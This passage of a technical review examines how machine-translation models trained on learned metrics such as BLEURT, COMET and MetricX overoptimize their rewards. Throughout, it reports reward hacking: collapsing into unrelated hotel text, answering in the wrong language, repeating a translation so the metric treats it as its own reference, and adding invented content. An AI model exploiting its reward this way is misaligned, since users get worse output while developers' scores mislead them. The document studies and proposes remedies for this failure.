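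They conclude that BLEURT training improved coverage and tended to improve adequacy. The votes support this only weakly. Over all three languages, coverage was better in 23% of cases and worse in 17%. With 150 sentences, a gap that large would arise by chance about a quarter of the time. Fluency was better in 21% and worse in 21%. Adequacy was better in 24% and worse in 22%, while a model trained on smoothed BLEU had better adequacy in 26% and worse in 16% against the same baseline.

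The votes do make a collapse like the one on English–German very unlikely, since the workers would have noticed if the output had been hotel reviews. They also show that BLEU can drop a lot without the translations getting much worse. On Japanese, BLEU fell by eight points and the two versions differed by about 12 tokens per sentence, yet the votes on adequacy were nearly even.

The researchers also checked 40 translations whose BLEURT scores had risen sharply while their smoothed BLEU scores had fallen. They judged 25 to be better than before, 10 about the same and 5 worse. They noticed that BLEURT has a weakness with rare words. In a constructed example, replacing one wrong surname with another changed the score considerably.

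The direction of translation is the best-supported explanation for the two studies' different results. Shu and colleagues translated only into English, and Yan and colleagues also saw no collapse in that direction, even with BLEURT-20 and MRT. The margin in Shu and colleagues' loss may also have kept their models closer to the starting point, but nobody has tried their method on English–German, so its contribution is unknown. Translating into English doesn't remove the risk entirely, since the repetitive translations in Pang and colleagues' experiment were in English.

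### Likelihood and combined metrics

Yan and colleagues tested two remedies on English–German. One mixes the MRT loss with the ordinary likelihood loss, as Google had done with its GLEU reward in 2016:

$$\mathcal{L}=\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{MRT}}+(1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{likelihood}}$$

The likelihood term raises the probability of the reference regardless of the metric's score, so it pulls the model back towards real translations even when all the candidates are bad. With λ at 0.4 or 0.6, BLEU and BERTScore stayed about the same, while BLEURT, COMET and UniTE rose. Stopping plain MRT before the collapse gave larger gains on those three metrics but lowered BLEU and BERTScore.

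The other remedy is to reward the model on two metrics together. Combining BLEURT with either BERTScore or COMET prevented the collapse, and the entropy of the outputs returned to 11.55 bits. When the model learned the hotel text in the earlier run, BLEURT rose by less than 0.15 while COMET fell from about 0.5 to about −1.6, so the text would sharply lower a reward that counts both equally. Training on BLEURT and COMET raised COMET and UniTE by about 14.5% without the loss of BLEU that came with training on COMET alone.

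Automatic scores are the only evidence that either remedy improved the translations. The gain in UniTE is not fully independent confirmation, because UniTE and COMET use the same pretrained language model, and Yan and colleagues found that metrics that share one tend to agree.

A KL penalty is a common alternative to the likelihood loss, but it did not prevent the failures that Pang and colleagues saw in translation, and repetition remained a problem even when the penalty was large. Such a penalty probably works better against a collapse than against small flaws, because adding an ellipsis changes a translation's probability much less than replacing the whole text with a hotel review. Pang and colleagues consider new human ratings of the model's latest outputs an effective way to fix the reward, but these ratings are expensive for translation.

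A lexical metric is enough to detect a collapse. Zouhar and colleagues recommend checking COMET results with BLEU or chrF to catch malformed outputs, and BLEU would have revealed the hotel text immediately for English–German.

Combining metrics can't correct an error that all of them penalize too little, as Yan and colleagues acknowledge. Wrong numbers may be one such error. In the learned metrics that Karpinska and colleagues tested, a wrong number lowered the score by at most 7% as much as a practically empty translation did.

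## Language models trained on COMET: rising COMET, falling BLEU

When Yan and colleagues trained models on COMET, BLEU fell in every translation direction. Since 2025, researchers have also seen COMET rise and BLEU fall when they train large language models to translate by reinforcement learning. A fall in BLEU can reflect harmless paraphrase, but it can also mean that the model leaves out part of the source or translates it vaguely.

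### Three rewards for one model

*MT-R1-Zero* (Feng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) adapts the training method of DeepSeek's R1-Zero to translation. DeepSeek had trained that model on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems, without giving it examples of how to reason. Translation has no single correct answer, so Feng and colleagues rewarded metric scores instead. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on 13,130 Chinese and English sentence pairs, using GRPO with eight outputs per source and no KL penalty.

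Each output had to contain reasoning between one pair of tags and the translation between another. A program checked the tags first:

$$r=\begin{cases}-3 & \text{if the format is wrong}\\ 1+S & \text{if the format is right}\end{cases}$$

The quality score *S* was BLEU for the lexical reward, COMETKiwi for the semantic reward, and the sum of the two for the mixed reward. Both metrics run from 0 to 1. COMETKiwi is a QE metric, so the semantic reward did not use references.

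Because the penalty is large, the model learns the format first. If one of eight outputs lacks a tag and the other seven each receive a reward of about 1.65, the faulty output has an advantage of −2.65 and the others about 0.38. A difference of 0.1 in translation quality changes an advantage by only 0.07. Once all eight outputs have the right format, the constant 1 cancels out and only the metric affects the advantages.

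| | English–Chinese BLEU | COMETKiwi | xCOMET | Chinese–English BLEU | COMETKiwi | xCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B before training | 15.90 | 52.05 | 67.13 | 14.26 | 64.86 | 76.76 |
| 3B, lexical reward | 33.70 | 60.58 | 65.67 | 21.53 | 66.33 | 81.69 |
| 3B, semantic reward | 24.32 | 69.75 | 76.92 | 18.41 | 70.33 | 85.98 |
| 3B, mixed reward | 36.27 | 65.05 | 72.10 | 22.54 | 68.84 | 84.08 |
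| 7B before training | 31.14 | 63.38 | 69.83 | 18.23 | 68.27 | 84.99 |
| 7B, lexical reward | 40.11 | 64.57 | 70.21 | 23.56 | 65.35 | 82.12 |
| 7B, semantic reward | 23.07 | 72.07 | 79.37 | 16.62 | 71.66 | 86.07 |
| 7B, mixed reward | 40.97 | 69.43 | 76.36 | 23.98 | 70.81 | 86.17 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 38.63 | 70.39 | 78.24 | 22.55 | 71.69 | 87.32 |

With the semantic reward, the 7B model lost eight BLEU points on English–Chinese while its COMETKiwi score rose by almost nine. The lexical reward had the opposite effect on Chinese–English, where BLEU rose by 5.3 points and both COMETKiwi and xCOMET fell by about 2.9. The 3B model gained BLEU even with the semantic reward, probably because its translations were so bad at first that any improvement brought them closer to the reference.

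Feng and colleagues describe, with examples, the translations from models trained on BLEU as literal and those from models trained on COMETKiwi as faithful in meaning but freer in wording.

The mixed reward produced the highest BLEU for both model sizes and both directions, higher even than training on BLEU alone. The 7B model also kept 70% to 75% of the COMETKiwi gain. Adding the two scores shows why the mixed reward discourages the loss of BLEU. On English–Chinese, the 7B model's BLEU and COMETKiwi added up to 94.5 before training, 95.1 after semantic training and 110.4 after mixed training. The mixed reward would therefore have been barely higher for the semantic model's translations than for the original ones. This comparison is approximate because the reward uses sentence-level BLEU.

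Feng and colleagues compare systems by the average of BLEU, COMETKiwi and xCOMET. On English–Chinese, the 7B mixed model scores 62.25 and GPT-4o scores 61.86. This comparison favors the 7B model because it was trained with BLEU and COMETKiwi in its reward, and xCOMET comes from the same developers as COMETKiwi.

Llama and Tower models also often passed the format check by putting placeholder text between the reasoning tags. This probably hurt their scores little, since a Qwen model trained without reasoning scored 69.62 in COMETKiwi on English–Chinese, compared with 69.43 for one required to reason.

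In a separate experiment, Feng and colleagues used reference-based COMET-22 as the reward in several Germanic languages and Chinese. COMET-22 rose steadily, but their training curves show only COMET-22 and xCOMET, so we can't tell from them whether BLEU fell.

### Vague paraphrases and copied words

Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Translation with Thought*, interpret the divergence as reward hacking. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 20,000 sentence pairs from fields such as law, medicine and fiction. When a COMET-type metric was the only measure of quality in the reward, it rose while BLEU fell rapidly. They attribute the fall to vague paraphrases and to source words copied into the translation. A training curve shows the fall in BLEU, but not how much each kind of error contributed.

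Their remedy resembles the mixed reward in MT-R1-Zero, with COMET-22 in place of COMETKiwi:

$$r=r_{\text{format}}+\text{BLEU}+\text{COMET}-\lambda\,r_{\text{rep}}$$

The last term, $r_{\text{rep}}$, penalizes repetitive reasoning. It is the share of 20-token sequences in the reasoning that repeat earlier ones, so if 70 of 100 are distinct, $r_{\text{rep}}$ is 0.3. With this reward, BLEU and COMET rose together.

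The reward does not measure whether the reasoning is useful. In Ye and colleagues' first experiments, three stock sentences soon made up 73% of the reasoning for Chinese–English. The most common was a plan to identify the key phrases and build a coherent sentence. Ye and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the final models on about 7,000 examples of reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 before reinforcement learning.

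The KL penalty had little effect. As its weight varied from 0 to 0.05, BLEU stayed between 29.7 and 30.8 and COMET between 82.2 and 82.5. But that test used the mixed reward, whose BLEU term already ties the wording to the reference. Feng and colleagues tested a KL penalty with the COMETKiwi reward but measured only COMETKiwi and output length, so it is unclear whether the penalty would have kept BLEU from falling.

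### A reward model that keeps up with the translations

Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *RIVAL*, saw a learned reward fail within one training run. At the video platform Bilibili, they wanted to improve Qwen2.5-7B's English translations of colloquial Chinese subtitles. They had no human references, so they used GPT-4o's translations as the strong examples $y_s$ and Qwen's own as the weak ones $y_w$. They then trained a 72-billion-parameter reward model to score the strong translation higher by minimizing

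$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\frac{e^{r(x,y_s)}}{e^{r(x,y_s)}+e^{r(x,y_w)}}$$

The reward model ranked 99.5% of pairs correctly. When Li and colleagues used it to train Qwen, the reward kept rising. But by GPT-4o's ratings, the gap between Qwen's translations and the strong translations first narrowed and then widened. Qwen had begun adding text that was not in the source. This training gave worse results than ordinary fine-tuning on GPT-4o's translations.

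Li and colleagues attribute this to the change in Qwen's output. The reward model was trained only on errors Qwen made before its own training, and Qwen made different errors afterwards. The 99.5% accuracy did not guard against this, because any consistent difference in style between GPT-4o and Qwen would have been enough to tell their translations apart.

RIVAL retrains the reward model in rounds. In each round, the current version of Qwen translates the source texts again, and its outputs become the new weak examples. The researchers discard any that closely resemble the strong translation and add some from earlier rounds. They train the reward model to rank the strong translations above the weak ones, then train Qwen on the updated reward with GRPO. If Qwen has started to invent content, the new weak examples will include it, and the reward model can learn to penalize it. Pang and colleagues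 had suggested collecting new human ratings, but RIVAL doesn't need them because it assumes that the strong translation is always better.

Even so, the problem returned on the subtitles. GPT-4o's average rating, on a scale from 1 to 4, rose from 3.26 after the first round to 3.68 after the second, then fell to 3.53 after the third, while COMETKiwi rose from 66.27 to 66.49 in the third round. For their experiments on WMT data, Li and colleagues therefore also had the reward model predict the translation's BLEU score.

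| | English–Chinese BLEU | COMETKiwi | Chinese–English BLEU | COMETKiwi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.50 | 65.41 | 25.60 | 68.61 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 38.77 | 71.39 | 32.22 | 71.88 |
| Ranking only, round 1 | 33.34 | 69.64 | 28.32 | 69.91 |
| Ranking only, round 2 | 31.74 | 70.83 | 27.65 | 71.19 |
| Ranking only, round 3 | 30.14 | 71.91 | 26.73 | 73.28 |
| Ranking and BLEU, round 1 | 34.76 | 69.12 | 29.52 | 70.16 |
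| Ranking and BLEU, round 2 | 38.62 | 69.72 | 32.90 | 72.37 |
| Ranking and BLEU, round 3 | 39.39 | 72.60 | 33.42 | 73.61 |

With ranking alone, BLEU fell after the first round while COMETKiwi kept rising. COMETKiwi was not the reward here, so its rise is somewhat better evidence of real improvement than the same rise in MT-R1-Zero. With the BLEU prediction, both scores rose in every round, and COMETKiwi finished slightly higher than with ranking alone.

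Li and colleagues had the reward model predict BLEU because a reference can contain errors and gives only one wording. The predictions were off by an average of 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1, but were evidently accurate enough to keep BLEU from falling.

The gains did not carry over to other languages. After three rounds with both rewards, COMETKiwi for English–German, which was not part of the training, fell from 71.53 to 68.74. RIVAL's assumption also weakens as the model improves. Once Qwen translates as well as the strong examples, the reward model can tell them apart only by differences unrelated to quality.

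### Rewards for marked errors

COMET-type rewards don't always lower BLEU. In *Aligning Neural Machine Translation Models*, Ramos, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) trained a T5 model with COMET, its QE version or BLEU as the reward. They report that reinforcement learning improved both lexical and neural metrics, whereas minimum-Bayes-risk decoding had improved mainly the neural ones. They took their training translations from beam search, while Feng and colleagues used random samples, so the T5 model probably explored fewer unusual wordings. They also filtered the large, noisy training sets, keeping the best 500,000 of 4.5 million English–German pairs.

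In *Fine-Grained Reward Optimization for Machine Translation using Error Severity Mappings*, Ramos's group replaced the single score per sentence with a reward for each token. The metric xCOMET marks errors as minor, major or critical. Tokens in these errors earned 4, 2 and 1 points respectively, and all other tokens earned 8. If a ten-token translation contains a two-token major error, eight tokens earn 8 points each and two earn 2 each, so the rewards show the model where the error is.

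On English–French, the usual MQM penalties of 1, 5 and 25 gave an xCOMET score of 91.01, no better than fine-tuning (91.07), while the new values gave 92.17. The researchers attribute the difference to smoother steps between severities. Because the new values are all positive, a longer translation can receive more reward, but they expect the limit on the size of each update to reduce this effect.

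On English–French, BLEU rose from 45.63 to 46.58 while chrF fell from 67.59 to 60.07, and the pattern was similar on French–English. This is hard to explain, because paraphrase or missing content would normally lower both metrics. The researchers suggest that token-level training neglects character-level accuracy, but chrF did not fall on English–German, or when they used BLEU as the token-level reward. A difference in how they calculated chrF might also explain the fall.

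The study also tested contrastive preference optimization (CPO), a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning. It uses pairs of translations in which a metric has scored $y^+$ above $y^-$, and minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\log p_\theta(y^+\mid x)-\beta\log p_\theta(y^-\mid x)\big)-\log p_\theta(y^+\mid x)$$

Here σ is the logistic function. The first term widens the gap in probability between the two translations, and the second raises the probability of the better one. Gisserot-Boukhlef, Rei and colleagues (2024) had found in *Is Preference Alignment Always the Best Option to Enhance LLM-Based Translation?* that CPO reliably raised the metric used to choose the pairs but could make other metrics unstable, with neural and lexical metrics diverging.

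Ramos's group built its pairs with xCOMET. Two professional translators then rated 200 English–German sentences from 0 to 100.

| Training | BLEU | xCOMET | COMETKiwi | Translator 1 | Translator 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 43.07 | 94.97 | 72.57 | 64.5 | 54.2 |
| CPO with xCOMET | 42.30 | 95.31 | 73.08 | 59.5 | 53.2 |
| Reinforcement learning, xCOMET per sentence | 43.09 | 95.55 | 72.84 | 66.8 | 57.6 |
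| Reinforcement learning, xCOMET error marks | 42.63 | 96.18 | 75.16 | 66.9 | 56.1 |
| Human reference | – | – | – | 76.0 | 60.0 |

Both translators rated the CPO model below ordinary fine-tuning, although it scored higher on the learned metrics xCOMET and COMETKiwi. BLEU matched the translators' ranking, though one translator rated the two models only a point apart. Both translators also preferred reinforcement learning on xCOMET to fine-tuning, although BLEU hardly changed. Training on a COMET-type metric can therefore improve translations.

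The error marks raised COMETKiwi by 2.3 points more than the sentence-level reward did, but the translators saw no clear difference between the two. In a second evaluation, with a stronger model and many longer texts, the error marks beat the sentence-level reward by 2.3 points on the human scale, and by more on long sentences.

### Paraphrase or lost content?

The models whose BLEU fell sharply have had little human evaluation. MT-R1-Zero relies on automatic scores and examples. In the RIVAL study, three volunteers rated subtitle translations, but only to check whether GPT-4o's ratings agreed with people's. GPT-4o had also written the strong translations, so its ratings may favor models that imitate it.

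Ye and colleagues had three professional translators compare pairs of translations for 100 Chinese and English examples. They tested their final 14-billion-parameter model, which was trained with the mixed reward, not on COMET alone. The comparison therefore tests whether a higher average of BLEU, COMET and COMETKiwi means better translations, but it can't explain the fall in BLEU. On that average, their model beat the much larger DeepSeek-R1 both in the fields it had trained on (66.62 to 65.40) and in new ones (66.46 to 65.62). The translators preferred DeepSeek-R1 in 47% of cases and the trained model in 41%. They also preferred DeepSeek-V3, by 40.5% to 27.5%, though its average was lower than the trained model's in the familiar fields and higher in the new ones. With 100 examples, the preference for DeepSeek-R1 could be due to chance, but the translators did not confirm the trained model's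 lead.

Ye and colleagues also used a language model to sort translation errors by type. Accuracy errors made up 55% of their model's errors, the highest share among eight systems. Style errors made up 26%, the lowest share, which they present as an improvement. But these are shares of each system's own errors, so a drop in style errors would raise the share of accuracy errors even if the number of accuracy errors stayed the same. Accuracy errors per sentence would have been a better measure of lost content.

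Indirect evidence is mixed on whether the fall in BLEU comes from paraphrase or from exploiting the metric. Shu and colleagues' Japanese–English result suggests that a fall of eight BLEU points can be mostly paraphrase. But a system can translate well without scoring as low as Feng and colleagues' 7B semantic model, which scored 23.1 BLEU on English–Chinese. The eight established systems they tested scored between 34.9 and 41.1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was only 1.7 points behind the semantic model in COMETKiwi and 15.6 points ahead in BLEU. Some of the semantic model's unusual wording probably came from exploiting the metric, unless it produces a range of good wordings that none of the other systems use.

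COMETKiwi scores are also weak evidence of the quality of current systems. *Hy-MT3*, the report on Tencent's translation models, lists how well metrics agreed with human ratings at WMT 2026, averaging segment-level and system-level agreement. An older version of COMETKiwi than the one Feng and colleagues used scored 0.575, compared with 0.681 for xCOMET, 0.736 for COMET-22 and 0.746 for chrF. These figures give no reason to trust COMETKiwi over a lexical metric when COMETKiwi rises and the lexical metric falls.

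Bilingual annotators could separate paraphrase from lost content directly by marking omissions and mistranslations in the outputs before and after training. A cheaper test would score the same outputs against several references with different wording, like the paraphrased ones that Freitag and colleagues used. These references would recover much of the BLEU lost to harmless rewording, but missing content would still match none of them. The number and name checks that Amrhein and Sennrich used would catch some of the remaining errors.

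### Rewards in released systems

Developers of released systems such as Omnilingual MT also combine rewards. Google's TranslateGemma (2026), a family of open translation models based on Gemma 3, was trained with reinforcement learning on an ensemble of reward models. According to its technical report, these include a QE version of MetricX and AutoMQM, which marks errors in the style of MQM.

The *Hy-MT3* report doesn't describe the rewards or the training method, and it doesn't mention overoptimization. It does count errors by type, which the studies of COMET rewards mostly don't do. On 5,000 real-world texts, the share of translations with omissions or additions fell from 21.2% for the previous version, Hy-MT2, to 5.5%, and the share with mistranslations fell from 56.0% to 31.8%. Hy-MT2 sometimes continued or completed the source text on its own, much as Li and colleagues' model invented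 subtitles, but the report doesn't attribute this to a reward.

These counts come from TransRubric, a language-model judge that Tencent built to measure progress and guide development. In a test on 651 pairs of translations, it agreed with expert-revised ratings 59.9% of the time, compared with an average of 54.7% for ten human annotators. If Tencent used it to choose between versions of Hy-MT3, the lower error counts may partly reflect errors that the judge misses. The human evaluation of Hy-MT3 covers only game texts and does not include Hy-MT2, so it can't confirm the drop in omissions.

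## Untranslated text and wrong languages: what a reference prevents

Many languages have hardly any human translations to use as references. Developers can still train on quality estimation (QE) scores, which need only source text, but such rewards can lead to much cruder errors than vague paraphrase. For example, a model in *Mending the Holes*, by Yifeng Liu and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, mostly answered in the wrong language.

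### A reward that ignores the target language

Liu and colleagues collected untranslated news text, 250 sentences for each of 1,016 translation directions. They chose directions in which the models they tested translated badly but not hopelessly. They trained LLaMAX3-8B, which translates among about 100 languages, using GRPO with a small KL penalty. For the reward, they used MetricX-24 run without a reference. MetricX predicts a translation's MQM penalty, from 0 to 25, and they rewarded low predicted penalties.

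The share of outputs in the wrong language rose from 7.7% before training to 92.4% after. The average output shrank from 83 tokens to 40, while the references averaged 62. The shorter outputs may be missing content, but the change of language could also explain part of the drop, because language models usually split text in less common languages into more tokens.

The researchers give scores for wrong outputs for an English sentence that was meant to be translated into Chinese. The sentence says that the doorbell company Ring started because its founder couldn't hear his doorbell from his garage workshop. An English rewording had a penalty of 0.66, less than the 1 point that MQM assigns to a minor error. A Japanese translation had a penalty of 3.59. A Chinese output said that the company's main business had been attracting customers with doorbells, and its penalty of 3.70 was still below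 the 5 points for one major error. The examples don't include scores for correct translations, so the outcome of training is better evidence that wrong outputs can earn more reward than right ones.

MetricX-24 can't be used to check whether a Japanese translation is in the right language, because its input contains the source and the output but not the name of the requested language. A reference would show which language was requested. Without one, a model that writes better Japanese than Swahili can get a higher reward by answering a request for Swahili in Japanese.

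An untranslated paraphrase should be easier to detect, since it is in the same language as the source. But MetricX-24 had little chance to learn this. Juraska and colleagues added six kinds of artificial examples to its training data, including empty, truncated and unrelated translations, but none that were in the wrong language or left the source untranslated.

### A translation that supplies its own reference

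After training on the QE reward, a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, improved its MetricX score in another way. Every output contained a translation, then a line meaning "Chinese translation:", then the same translation again. One output, for a sentence about USA Gymnastics, never mentioned gymnastics but had a penalty of only 2.91.

Liu and colleagues attribute this to MetricX's optional reference. The metric's input is a single text in which labels mark the source, the candidate translation and, if there is one, the reference. A repeated translation makes the input resemble one in which the reference is identical to the candidate. One of the six kinds of artificial examples consisted of such pairs, which Juraska and colleagues had labeled as perfect.

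The explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not test it separately. Repetition alone doesn't usually raise the score. In source-only mode, MetricX-24 scored an ordinary translation better than the same text printed twice in 98% of cases. The line between the two copies may matter because it resembles the label before a reference. Scoring the outputs with and without that line would test this. The larger models, Qwen3-8B and LLaMAX3-8B, did not repeat their translations in this way. Juraska and colleagues kept a single model for scoring with and without references in MetricX-25, so it may have the same weakness.

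### Repairing the reward

The repaired reward adds a language check and a measure of how well the words of the source and the translation correspond:

$$r(x,y)=\begin{cases}-25 & \text{if } y \text{ is in the wrong language}\\ -\text{MetricX}(x,y)+20\,F_1(x,y) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

GlotLID, a program that recognizes more than 1,600 languages, checks the output's language. An output in the wrong language receives a reward of −25, the lowest possible, so it never scores higher than one in the right language.

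To calculate $F_1$, a multilingual language model turns each word into a vector, and a program pairs source words with output words that have similar vectors. If it finds *a* pairs between a source of *m* words and an output of *n* words, precision is *a*/*n*, recall is *a*/*m*, and

$$F_1=\frac{2a}{m+n}$$

Suppose a ten-word source has a ten-word translation with eight matched pairs. $F_1$ is then 0.8, which adds 16 points to the reward. Adding ten words that match nothing in the source lowers $F_1$ to 16/30, which adds only 10.7 points. Cutting the translation to five words with four pairs has the same effect. Either change lowers the reward by 5.3 points, slightly more than the MQM penalty for a major error.

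The word measure doesn't penalize source words copied into the translation, because each one pairs perfectly with itself. GlotLID often missed outputs that mixed two languages, so Liu and colleagues used a second program, MaskLID, to find passages in another language and remove them before calculating $F_1$.

They tested the parts of the reward on FLORES-101, a set of sentences translated into 101 languages. In the table, spBLEU is BLEU calculated on word pieces instead of words, and xCOMET uses references. Outputs in the wrong language count as zero in xCOMET. Both scores are averages over translation from and into seven languages.

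| LLaMAX3-8B | Wrong language | Tokens per output | spBLEU | xCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 7.7% | 83 | 17.3 | 65.0 |
| MetricX only | 92.4% | 40 | 2.4 | 0.1 |
| MetricX and language check | 4.0% | 79 | 13.0 | 71.9 |
| Full reward | 4.4% | 65 | 19.5 | 71.3 |
| Human references | 0% | 62 | – | – |

The language check alone nearly eliminated wrong languages, but it left spBLEU four points lower than before training, while xCOMET was seven points higher. Liu and colleagues attribute the low spBLEU to added content. The average length doesn't confirm this, because the untrained model's outputs were even longer. Adding the word measure raised spBLEU by 6.4 points and brought the average length close to the references'. The paper's text describes the full reward as best on both metrics, but its figures show xCOMET slightly higher without the word measure.

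The same trade-off appeared when they varied the weight of $F_1$ on a development set. As the weight rose from 0 to 20, spBLEU rose from 12.9 to 19.7, while xCOMET fell from 73.6 to 72.5 and MetricX also got worse. Because the training optimized a learned metric, they trusted spBLEU more and chose 20. A weight of 5 would also have been reasonable, since it achieved 80% of the spBLEU gain and the highest xCOMET score, 74.0. At 25, all three metrics were worse than at 20.

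Native speakers compared translations from the fully trained model and the original LLaMAX, shown in random order. They preferred the trained model in 42% of cases and the original in 24% for Azerbaijani–Portuguese, and in 51% and 10% for English–Kannada. The full reward therefore improved on the starting model. However, native speakers did not compare the fully trained model with the version trained without the word measure, and the automatic metrics give conflicting results about which of those two is better.

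Some of the improvement comes from answering in the right language. When the target was Swahili, the share of outputs in Swahili rose from 83% to nearly 100%, and xCOMET rose from 53.7 to 62.2. If the original model's other outputs had been as good as its Swahili ones, xCOMET would have been about 64, so the language change could explain the whole xCOMET gain. spBLEU rose by about 30%, more than the roughly 20% expected from the language change alone.

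### Simple rules for length and language

He, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Machine Translation with Human Feedback*, had reported similar errors with older QE metrics. They sampled eight translations of each sentence, fine-tuned the model on the one with the highest QE score, and repeated the process. With COMET-QE, an early QE version of COMET, the reward rose while BLEURT eventually fell in three of four settings.

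In one Chinese–English example, the correct translation was "The rule of drinking Red Label Whisky:", which scored 2.84. When the output continued with five invented tips, such as never drinking alone, it scored 5.60. A German translation scored 4.58.

Such errors were rare for much of the training and then suddenly became common. Selecting the highest-scoring of several samples can produce this pattern. Suppose 1% of samples contain an error that always gets the highest score. With eight samples per sentence, a sample with the error is selected for 8% of sentences. If the model learns to make the error at the rate it was selected, that share rises to 47% in the next round and 99% in the one after that. Real fine-tuning changes a model more slowly, but the growth is similar.

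He et al. excluded every candidate that was in the wrong language or had an unusual length relative to the source. Their length limit was strict, permitting only the range of ratios that covered the most common half of their training pairs. For translation between Ukrainian and English or Czech, Meta's multilingual model NLLB had a BLEURT score of 59.4 before this training. Training with COMET-QE alone lowered the score to 41.4, while training with COMET-QE and the rules raised it to 65.9.

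BLEURT fell slightly, with or without the rules, when the researchers used UniTE without references as the reward for NLLB on German, Chinese and English. They suspect that other errors caused the drop, and note that hallucinations of normal length in the right language would pass both tests. Professional translators judged a Llama model trained with the rules to be as good as or better than before in 92.5% of English–Chinese cases and 87.3% of Chinese–English cases, but they did not rate a model trained without the rules.

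A reward without references doesn't always cause a collapse. Garcia-Estrada, Escolano and Fonallosa (2026), in *Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT*, trained NLLB using the average of CometKiwi and LaBSE as the reward. LaBSE measures how close the output is in meaning to the source, so an untranslated copy gets a perfect score. Yet chrF++ rose for all 13 target languages, by up to five points. They suspected reward hacking only for Yoruba with the larger of two models, where chrF++ rose by 0.12 and COMET-22 fell slightly.

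Garcia-Estrada and colleagues trained only a small set of added weights and used a KL penalty, which may have kept the model from learning to copy the source. The penalty can't be enough on its own, because Liu and colleagues used one too. Choosing NLLB can't be enough either, because He and colleagues saw it collapse.

### How far a reference protects

None of these studies trained the same model on the same metric with and without references, although MetricX-24 would make this easy. The best available evidence comes from scoring wrong-language outputs with reference-based metrics.

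For example, He and colleagues trained an NLLB model on COMET-QE and evaluated it with reference-based COMET-22. The table shows the average over four translation directions and the results for Czech–Ukrainian alone, on scales from 0 to 100.

| NLLB | COMET-22, average | chrF, average | COMET-22, Czech–Ukrainian | chrF, Czech–Ukrainian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before QE training | 71.2 | 39.5 | 57.3 | 25.7 |
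| COMET-QE reward | 73.6 | 20.7 | 73.8 | 10.3 |
| COMET-QE reward with rules | 79.3 | 49.8 | 72.0 | 43.3 |

Without the rules, many outputs were in the wrong language, but the average COMET-22 score still rose. For Czech–Ukrainian, COMET-22 scored this model above the one trained with the rules, although its chrF score was a quarter as high. He and colleagues suggest that COMET-22 and COMET-QE are similar enough to share the weakness. BLEURT, which doesn't use the source, fell sharply. It detected the failure that COMET missed, even though using BLEURT as a reward had led to the hotel text.

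To measure the weakness, Zouhar and colleagues took one system's translations of the same English texts into three languages and scored them with COMET-22 as if they were all in the requested language. For comparison, they scored empty lines and unrelated sentences in the right language.

| COMET-22 score | Russian requested | Ukrainian requested | Chinese requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right language | 0.853 | 0.832 | 0.862 |
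| Russian output | – | 0.807 | 0.655 |
| Ukrainian output | 0.797 | – | 0.644 |
| Chinese output | 0.536 | 0.540 | – |
| Unrelated sentence | 0.463 | 0.472 | 0.435 |
| Empty line | 0.316 | 0.329 | 0.391 |

Translating into Russian instead of Ukrainian lowered the COMET score by only 0.025, even with a Ukrainian reference. A model that writes good Russian but poor Ukrainian could raise its score by switching languages. Chinese output lowered the score much more, but it still scored higher than a fluent Russian or Ukrainian sentence with the wrong meaning.

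How much a reference helps against empty output depends on the translation direction. On German–English, the score gap between a real system's translations and empty lines was 0.50 with the reference-based COMET-22 and 0.26 with the reference-free CometKiwi. CometKiwi scored 8 of 550 real German–English translations below an empty line, while COMET-22 scored only one below it. On English–German and English–Chinese, the gaps were almost the same with both metrics. The two metrics also differ in their training, so the reference may not be the only reason for the German–English result.

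Other reference-based metrics also have trouble with output in the wrong language. In the 2023 round of *ACES*, this was one of the hardest types of error for the submitted metrics. The organizers suggest that metrics rely too much on multilingual language models, which represent sentences with the same meaning similarly whatever their language. Untranslated text is a less consistent problem. COMET-20 heavily penalized complete copies of the source in Amrhein and Sennrich's controls, but Ye and colleagues still saw copied source words when they trained with a COMET-type reward.

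Zouhar and colleagues recommend giving empty outputs and outputs in the wrong language a score of zero, and checking COMET results against BLEU or chrF. Both are lexical metrics, which score most text in another language close to zero, especially if the script differs. He and colleagues point out that language identification is unreliable for languages with very little text, so the language check is harder to apply where references are scarcest.

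## Google's human evaluations of minimum-Bayes-risk decoding, 2022 to 2024

MBR decoding also needs no human references, but it still relies on a metric. Google researchers had professional translators rate the translations in three studies. In the first two, MBR decoding with BLEURT beat beam search. In the third, which used a large language model to translate, MBR decoding with a single metric did not generally beat greedy decoding and was sometimes significantly worse.

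### BLEURT against beam search

*High Quality Rather than High Model Probability* (Freitag, Grangier and colleagues, 2021), which appeared in a journal in 2022, tested translation between English and German. For each of about 1,000 news sentences, the researchers drew 1,000 random samples and compared every sample with every other. Their utility metrics were smoothed BLEU, chrF, YiSi and two versions of BLEURT. YiSi matches words by their vectors, much as BERTScore does, and is not trained on human ratings. BLEURT v0.2 was further trained on artificial examples, including unrelated sentence pairs, because random samples can be very bad.

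Nine professional translators marked errors in the translations using MQM, where lower scores are better. The BLEURT scores and log-probabilities in the table are for English–German.

| | BLEURT v0.2 score | Log-probability | MQM, English–German | MQM, German–English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human translation | 75.6 | −38.0 | 0.388 | 0.447 |
| Beam search | 71.6 | −11.5 | 2.030 | 0.345 |
| MBR with BLEU | 70.5 | −11.2 | 1.855 | 0.323 |
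| MBR with chrF | 71.4 | −13.2 | 2.139 | 0.380 |
| MBR with YiSi | 71.6 | −11.4 | 2.445 | 0.307 |
| MBR with BLEURT v0.1 | 77.1 | −18.7 | 1.571 | 0.302 |
| MBR with BLEURT v0.2 | 79.0 | −24.4 | 1.661 | 0.272 |

On English–German, minimum-Bayes-risk decoding with either version of BLEURT was significantly better than beam search. On German–English, the differences were small, and the human translation came last because it contained critical errors.

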